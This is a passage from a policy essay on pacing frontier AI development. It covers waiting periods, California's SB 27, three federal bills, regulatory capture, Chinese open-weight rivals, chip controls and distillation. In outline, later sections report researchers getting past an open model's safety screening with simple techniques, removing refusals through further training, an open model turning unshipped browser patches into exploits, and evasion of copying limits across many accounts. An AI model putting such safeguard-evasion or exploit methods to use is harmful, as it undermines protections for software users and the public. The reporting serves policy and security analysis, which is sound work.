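A 90-day wait makes little difference when a new model speeds up research only slightly, but if the model makes research ten times as fast, the kind of acceleration the rule is meant to prevent, the next model takes more than five times as long with the wait as without it. However, the old model can keep working during the wait. If it could build a successor by itself in 80 days, a 90-day wait would have no effect, so the rule would have to become stricter as older models became that fast.

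Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day wait of its own. Parekh reports that the company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. If a new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, the 14-day wait sets Anthropic back less than five days per model. A 90-day wait would set it back a month per model while its rivals continued without waiting. If a law imposed the same wait on every developer, each would lose about the same time and could keep its place in the race.

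A wait that applies only to a "much stronger" model is easy to avoid. If the law set the threshold at a 10 percent improvement, a company could make three successive improvements of 9 percent and have a model almost 30 percent better without waiting.

A California bill, SB 27, deals with this by counting the waiting period from the last change to the model's parameters. State Senator Josh Becker introduced it in early December 2026, and its limits would apply from April 1, 2027. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a developer could train and test the model during the waiting period, sell access to it and use it for safety and security, but not use it to automate its own research. But repairing a fault in the model could restart the wait, which gives a developer a reason to put off repairs.

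SB 27 would also limit the share of a developer's computing power that goes to research, including training, experiments and AI agents. It would cover companies that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations. In Gan's model, developers decide how large almost exactly this share should be. Only a cap far below 1 percent makes a catastrophe unlikely in the model, because computing power keeps doubling and a fixed share allows more research every year.

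Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project support SB 27 and have advised one of its sponsors. The project has also proposed capping the risk itself. A developer could train or use a more capable model only after convincing a regulator, with a safety case, that the risk was below the limit. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. The developer might argue that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop the model if it tried, or that it can be trusted not to try.

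Such a cap would let companies advance as fast as safety research allows. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, the law would hold every developer at the safety threshold, including those that would rather go past it. The cap would also reward developers for better safety methods, since a company with a stronger safety case could move sooner.

The cap would have to cover the industry's total risk. If ten developers each ran a 1 percent risk of catastrophe per year, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be almost 10 percent. To keep the total to about 1 percent, the regulator would have to limit each developer to about 0.1 percent and lower that limit whenever another developer joined.

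Nobody can yet measure the risk from an AI model that precisely. Nuclear engineers estimate the chance of a meltdown from decades of data on pumps and valves, and AI developers have nothing comparable. A developer may also write a safety case to confirm what it already believes. After a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, an official review found that its safety case had been a paperwork exercise full of errors, written by people who assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. A regulator would need experts able to challenge a developer's safety case, and would have to refuse permission when they couldn't determine whether it was sound.

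### The three federal bills

As of early December 2026, Congress has three serious proposals for governing frontier AI, and none is law. Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

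| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | Mostly the developer, with no binding federal safety standards | The government, through its conditions for approval | The government |
| Who checks | Private verifiers | Private verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Who can stop a model | The government, if the model is dangerous | The government, by refusing approval before release | The Secretary of Commerce |
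| Limit on pace | None | None, apart from the time approval takes | The regulator may require one |

A federal law would bind companies more firmly than the Frontier Model Forum, because they can resign from the Forum. The July version of FRONTIER covered any developer in interstate or foreign commerce that had started training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company could avoid it only by staying below the threshold or by leaving the American market and losing most of its customers. In September, Schiff argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that the law should require independent monitors for all companies.

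MONITOR would add a license, so a developer would need approval before it could release a model. Any delay would then keep the developer from selling, because it would have to provide evidence first. Under an ordinary rule, a company can sell its model while the authorities gather evidence against it. However, a license for release doesn't necessarily cover internal deployment, and a company could use an unapproved model to build the next one while it waited.

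SAFE would cover this gap by also having evaluators test models before internal deployment. It is also the first of the bills to deal directly with speed. CAISI could require developers to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing a model, such as computing power. It could also require a certain amount of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues interpret as the power to ban fully automated AI research.

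Under the draft, each company would "specify" its bounds and keep to them. If CAISI lets companies choose their own numbers, a cautious company could commit to a slower pace than a reckless one, and the race would continue. The bounds would become a common rule only if CAISI held every developer to the same number.

All three bills let the government stop a model, but that power may not help against a company that breaks a rule without creating an obvious danger. Under the July version of FRONTIER, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model for 45 days, or for 90 after a written finding, and could renew the order. In the earlier example of a three-week lead and a 50 percent chance of being stopped, 45 days would be just long enough to deter a breach. But the Secretary would have to show an imminent risk of catastrophe, so a company that skipped a test and released a harmless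 model early would face only a fine.

That bill's ordinary fine was up to $1 million per violation per day. The company with $20 billion in revenue gained about $2.7 million a day from its early release, so it could pay the fine for a single violation and still profit. The fine for ignoring an emergency order was up to $10 million a day, and willful violations were a crime. Executives may worry more about a criminal charge, since the company can't serve a prison sentence for them.

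Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 have to be introduced again. SAFE is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties, and Maloy is its one Republican sponsor.

### Would the rules protect the leaders?

The idea behind David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture has a long history in economics. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Rules can protect large companies simply because compliance has fixed costs. If audits and evaluators cost $20 million a year, that is 0.1 percent of revenue for a developer with $20 billion in revenue and 40 percent for one with $50 million.

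The bills reduce this problem by placing the heaviest duties on the largest companies. The July version of FRONTIER required a verifier only for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue, and SB 27 has a spending threshold of $1 billion. But a rule based on revenue can miss a dangerous newcomer. A startup that had raised $20 billion and sold nothing would have fallen outside the two higher tiers of the July bill, however capable its model was.

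Capture can also mean that companies persuade lawmakers to ask less of everyone. In October 2026 Politico published a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it could make blocking a dangerous model legally harder than it already was. If so, Anthropic was serving its own interests, but not in the way Sacks suspected, by burdening its rivals. A leading company trying to keep out competitors would more likely ask for strict rules that it could meet and they could not.

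Amodei's November proposals are stronger than that draft, though Anthropic could still support a weaker bill when it came to a vote. He also wants states to remain free to go further than federal law in most areas. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei opposes letting companies use compliance with AI legislation as a defense when sued for harm. Both positions limit what a company could gain by capturing a single federal regulator. The July version of FRONTIER would have stopped states from adding their own rules on catastrophic risk, but none of the three current proposals overrides stronger state laws.

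Critics of the industry want the companies to have less say in the standard. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups asked for mandatory independent audits and binding standards set by the government. Jacobs similarly said that "No industry gets to police itself" when she presented the SAFE outline in November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

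A regulator can also serve the government in power instead of the industry. An administration that can license AI could punish a developer for defying it, as the Defense Department punished Anthropic. The Center for American Progress argues that the Trump administration's steps since April 2026 already amount to a licensing system, although the administration expressly denied creating one in a June executive order. If the Center is right, the alternative to a licensing law is informal pressure, and a law with published criteria and appeals to a court would restrain officials more.

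### Slow regulators and old thresholds

The SAFE AI Act would give the Secretary of Commerce emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Under the forecasts Gan used, a takeoff that began when the bill became law could be over before the limits on pace applied. The July version of FRONTIER gave the regulator 180 days to write its main rules, but the regulator would also have had to hire people who could apply them. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a requirement to test models before release is binding only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every release.

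Lawmakers could save time by writing the numbers into the law itself, since a fixed wait or a cap on computing power needs little interpretation. SB 27's sponsors therefore hope to have its limits in force within four months. But fixed numbers become outdated fastest. Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability to a third each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 10²⁵ in two years, and a law that covered only models above 10²⁶ would no longer apply to it.

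A regulator could fix this by changing the thresholds, but only if the law lets it change them in the right direction. According to the summary of the July FRONTIER bill, the regulator could raise them. Higher thresholds would exempt companies whose models had become ordinary, but wouldn't cover dangerous models that had become cheap to train. Measuring capability directly would avoid the problem, but would lead to the long arguments over test results described earlier. A law could combine the two by using computing power to decide which models to test and the test results to decide which rules apply.

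The other common objection is that American developers would lose ground to foreign ones that don't have to wait. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei believes the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China, such as chip export controls. The best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are about three months behind. A single 90-day wait would use up most of that lead if American developers made no progress during it, but under Amodei's rule they could keep selling the new model and doing research with the old one. In the table above, a 90-day wait delays their research by 30 days per model when the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, and by 81 days when it makes research ten times as fast.

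## What happens when some developers stay outside?

A rule that treats every developer alike still fails if it doesn't reach all of them. An outsider is a developer that isn't party to an agreement or that a rule doesn't reach. The White House accord's outsiders include Amazon and Microsoft in the United States and Moonshot and DeepSeek in China. A federal law would bind the American companies, but the Chinese ones could keep developing AI in China whatever Congress decided.

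Outsiders can take customers and staff from a company that holds back. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from the research group Epoch AI, notes that several of the most used models on OpenRouter, a service offering many companies' models, are Chinese. OpenRouter is a small part of the market, but each customer who switches to an outsider during a pause helps pay for its next model. Researchers tend to prefer working at the leading companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does. But a researcher who wants to build the most capable models has less reason to stay at a company that has stopped building them.

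### How long can the leaders wait?

Suppose the outsiders are three months behind the signatories of an agreement, and the signatories stop for six months. If the outsiders rely on their own research and keep their usual speed, they catch up after three months and are three months ahead when the pause ends. If both groups then move at the same speed, the outsiders stay ahead.

The answer changes if the outsiders were learning from the leaders' released models, because they run out of things to copy as they catch up. Suppose their own research brings 0.4 months of progress each month, and copying adds another 0.2 for each month they are behind. When they are three months behind, they make 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 month of progress each month, as fast as the leaders, so the gap stays at three months. Once the leaders stop, copying adds less as the gap shrinks. The outsiders draw level after 4.6 months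 and then make only 0.4 months of progress each month. The table compares this case with two others, all starting from a steady gap of three months.

| Outsiders' own research, compared with the leaders' speed | Outsiders draw level after | Position after six months | When the signatories resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no copying) | 3 months | Outsiders lead by 3 months | Outsiders stay ahead |
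| 40% | 4.6 months | Outsiders lead by 0.6 months | Signatories retake the lead within a month |
| 20% | 6 months | Level | Signatories pull ahead at once |

The signatories' lead lasts longer if they slow down instead of stopping. If they worked at half speed, a three-month lead over independent outsiders would last six months.

A lead over outsiders can be valuable even if it is temporary. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organizations Anthropic allowed to use Mythos Preview in spring 2026 used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months later, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, a model that anyone could download and that was also good at building attacks on its own. Its release did not undo the repairs defenders had already made.

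But defenders also have to deliver their repairs to users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM-5.3 studied security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet shipped. The model turned them into working attacks on six versions of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

### How far behind are the outsiders?

Raschka measures how far an open-weight model trails closed ones by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a broad index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. The gap for the best open model grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better one.

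Open-weight models are further behind the best closed models in some fields, such as hacking, than they are on average. Epoch AI put the average gap across many subjects at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. In July, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap in hacking at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

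Even for a single model, the estimated lag depends on the choice of test. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), a commentator's analysis, placed Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the US frontier on one index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on another. The first index gives more than half its weight to software agents and short coding problems, which were among Kimi's strengths. The second also accounts for each test's difficulty.

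These figures measure how long ago the leaders had the scores that outsiders have now, not how long an outsider would need to overtake them. In July, scaling01 also projected that Moonshot would reach the level of Mythos Preview on about December 23, more than eight months after Anthropic announced that model. By then Anthropic would have advanced further. Even excluding Mythos Preview, Anthropic's scores were rising by 18.1 points a year and Moonshot's by 13.8, so if those trends continued, Moonshot would never catch up.

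That forecast was probably too slow for hacking. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well in three simulated networks. Mythos 5, from June, is newer than Mythos Preview.

Overtaking the leading developers also takes more computing power than following them. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A company with so much less computing power can copy the leaders' methods or train on their models' answers, but it needs its own discoveries to overtake them. Epoch AI guesses that training on a leader's answers can make up for a severalfold gap in computing power, though probably not a tenfold one. Even a company that understood a new model on the day of its release might need another three months to train its own.

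All of these estimates leave out the leaders' unreleased models. If those models are two months ahead of the public ones, outsiders who seem three months behind are actually five, and they cannot copy the two months of progress that is unreleased. The leaders could then stop for longer than the public scores suggest.

### What Chinese developers have promised and done

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed the safety commitments of China's AI Industry Alliance, a government-backed industry body. They promised to test models for dangers, protect data and infrastructure, be open about what their models can do, and study the risks of the most advanced AI. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025), noted how similar these promises were to those of Western companies. But the Chinese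 commitments set no level of danger at which a company must stop.

The Seoul commitments do require such thresholds. Two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed the commitments after Z.ai. METR identified the signatories that had published a safety framework by December 2025, and none of these three companies was among them. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed.

In August 2026, Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, its most capable model, citing safety reasons. A researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly delaying a model's weights for safety, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Z.ai said it had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks.

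Fasano and colleagues got around these safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time with simple techniques that all failed against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor, but the nonprofit SaferAI had already found that the previous model, GLM-5.2, refused none of the hacking and biology tasks it was given, as The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports. Unlike closed developers, open-weight developers also can't stop people who run the model on their own computers from leaving out the screening and monitoring, or from training the model further until it stops refusing.

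Moonshot tried to deal with this by making Kimi K3.1 Pro less able to hack. It had noticed the model getting better at attacking software during training, although nobody had set out to teach it that. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot removed security-related material at two stages of training, from the general data and from the practice tasks, but kept ordinary coding tasks.

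Moonshot then measured the effect using recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the program and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results, which all come from Moonshot's own test.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
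| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the share of attacks that failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but the released model was still far better at hacking than Kimi K3. The removal seems to have done little harm to ordinary coding ability. The released model scored 65.7 percent on a test of coding agents, less than a point behind Claude Opus 5.5. An attacker who wants a stronger open model can download DeepSeek's, so developers who stay outside also weaken the effect of Moonshot's restraint.

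Moonshot's reason for the removal is more promising than the result. The company says that open models should not advance AI's hacking abilities, and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. If Moonshot kept to that principle while the leaders paused, it could match their hacking abilities but would not exceed them. But the principle applies only to hacking, and Moonshot alone decides whether a model satisfies it.

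### Chips, copying and market access

Computing power gives the United States the strongest hold over outsiders. The United States has received about 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 and China about 10 percent, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Chinese developers have partly made up for their smaller share by renting Nvidia chips in other countries, which they can use without importing them.

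A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 aims to close that route. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026) explains that advanced chips now need a license if they are for data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026). If losing access also halved the speed of an independent outsider three months behind, the outsider would need six months to catch up with leaders that had stopped.

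Enforcement may be difficult. Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of using Nvidia chips that were already under export controls. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that he also accused it of training Kimi K3 on the best answers of Anthropic's Fable model.

Leaders can limit such copying by blocking suspicious accounts or keeping their best models to themselves. But it doesn't take much text to transfer a model's skills. Epoch AI cites a case that needed only about 4 billion tokens. Spread over 10,000 accounts, that is 400,000 tokens each, an amount one busy programmer could use. Keeping models private works better, but it hides the leaders' progress from regulators and the public. Patel's proposal to make companies release their internal models would give outsiders more to copy.

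In the example where outsiders' own research runs at 40 percent of the leaders' speed, the steady gap is (1 − 0.4)/0.2 = 3 months. The next table shows what would happen if chip controls halved the outsiders' research speed, if the leaders halved the benefit of copying, or both.

| Measure | Steady gap | Outsiders draw level after the leaders stop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | 4.6 months |
| Chip controls | 4 months | 8 months |
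| Limits on copying | 6 months | 9.2 months |
| Both | 8 months | 16 months |

Chip controls widen the gap less than limits on copying do, but they still add a lot to the time the leaders can wait, because outsiders with little research of their own slow down as they catch up. The gap also takes time to widen. Halving copying would eventually widen it from three months to six, but after ten months it would still be almost five months, so leaders that stopped soon after taking the measure would have gained little.

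Governments can also make access to their markets conditional on safety. The EU's AI Act applies to foreign developers that offer their models in Europe, which gives those companies a reason to comply. Governments have less leverage over a developer that gives its model away. In January 2025 Italy's privacy regulator blocked DeepSeek's app, but people in Italy could still download the model. Governments could instead require cloud providers and software makers to offer only models that had passed a safety test. Most businesses would comply, although criminals running a model on their own machines would not.

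### Do these measures make pacing possible, or sharpen the race?

Amodei thinks chip controls help give American companies enough room to take precautions. Epoch AI expected in April that export controls and the difficulty of expanding Chinese chip production would keep the gap from narrowing much for two or three years. The models of racing partly support Amodei's view. In the version of Armstrong and colleagues' model in which capabilities are known, a leader whose lead doubles can adopt twice as much safety, up to the maximum.

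Alvin Wang Graylin and Paul Triolo take the opposite view in *There can be no winners in a US-China AI arms race* (2025). They argue that trying to hold China back encourages it to build its own technology and makes cooperation on safety harder. A developer that has lost access to chips could also cut testing to make up for slower training. scaling01 suggests that Chinese developers already test less thoroughly than American ones, which may save them about a month.

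Both effects could occur, but at different times, because controls can slow a rival within months while a new chip industry takes years to build. This is a reason to use the extra time soon, and to use it to slow down. If American companies instead use their larger lead to release models even faster, Chinese developers have little reason to see the controls as a safety measure or to expect that they would gain anything by slowing down themselves.

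A measure also does more to bring outsiders in if they can escape it by joining. Suppose staying outside is worth 10 to a company and joining is worth 7. An embargo that takes away 4 whether or not the company joins leaves it with 6 outside and 3 inside, so it still prefers to stay out. If the embargo ends when the company joins, the company has 6 outside and 7 inside, so it prefers to join. The United States would then have to trust the company's compliance enough to sell it chips, which requires inspections that neither government now allows.

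Companies could agree to pause only if every developer within a certain distance does the same. The length of the pause determines that distance. A six-month pause would have to include every independent developer less than six months behind, which by Raschka's count means both Amazon and Moonshot. By that count, a one-month pause would not need either of them. In Gan's model, one cautious developer out of three achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would, so an agreement limited to the most willing company would be a poor substitute.

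### Which small developers can a rule leave out?

Many outsiders are small companies that lawmakers exempt on purpose, since audits and paperwork cost them a larger share of their revenue. Whether this is safe depends on what the rule is for. A limit on pace is meant to stop companies from pushing each other to go faster. A developer two years behind the leaders puts no pressure on them, so the law can exempt it and raise the threshold for coverage as the leaders advance.

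Safeguards against weapons and hacking are different because the danger depends on what a model can do, not on who is ahead. A model that can guide someone through making a biological weapon is as dangerous from a company with 20 employees as from Google. Any exemption from these safeguards therefore has to end at the same level of capability every year. An exemption based on a fixed training cost or amount of computing power becomes dangerous once training such a model takes less than that.

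Copying can make an exemption dangerous much sooner. A small company could download a model with 32 billion parameters and train it on 4 billion tokens of a stronger model's answers. At six operations per parameter for each token, this would take about 8 × 10²⁰ operations, about 13,000 times less than the 10²⁵ at which SB 27 would begin to apply. Epoch AI describes a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers that scored 72.6 percent on a mathematics test, compared with 79.8 percent for DeepSeek-R1 itself. The copy was further behind on a test of difficult science questions, with 62.1 percent against 71.5. Epoch AI warns that copied models can do worse outside the tests they were trained for, but an attacker may need only a narrow skill.

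| Rule | Whom it can leave out | What the exemption should depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on pace or waiting period | Developers far behind the leaders | Distance from the best models |
| Embedded evaluators and yearly audits | Developers whose models show no dangerous abilities in a short test | Test results |
| Safeguards against misuse | Only developers whose models lack the dangerous ability | Test results |
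| Reports of serious incidents | Nobody, though a short form would do for small companies | |

The EU's AI Act already combines two of these approaches. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risks, but the European Commission can also apply the stricter duties to a model trained with less, based on its capabilities. Someone has to test small developers' models to find the dangerous ones, and if a government did this for free, it would remove much of the cost that justifies exempting those developers.

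A fixed threshold also gives large companies a way around the rule. A leading developer could fund a startup that stays just below the threshold, let it skip the safeguards, and buy the resulting model. To prevent this, a law could count the spending of a startup's main investors as the startup's own, and apply the full rule to any model that a larger company takes over.
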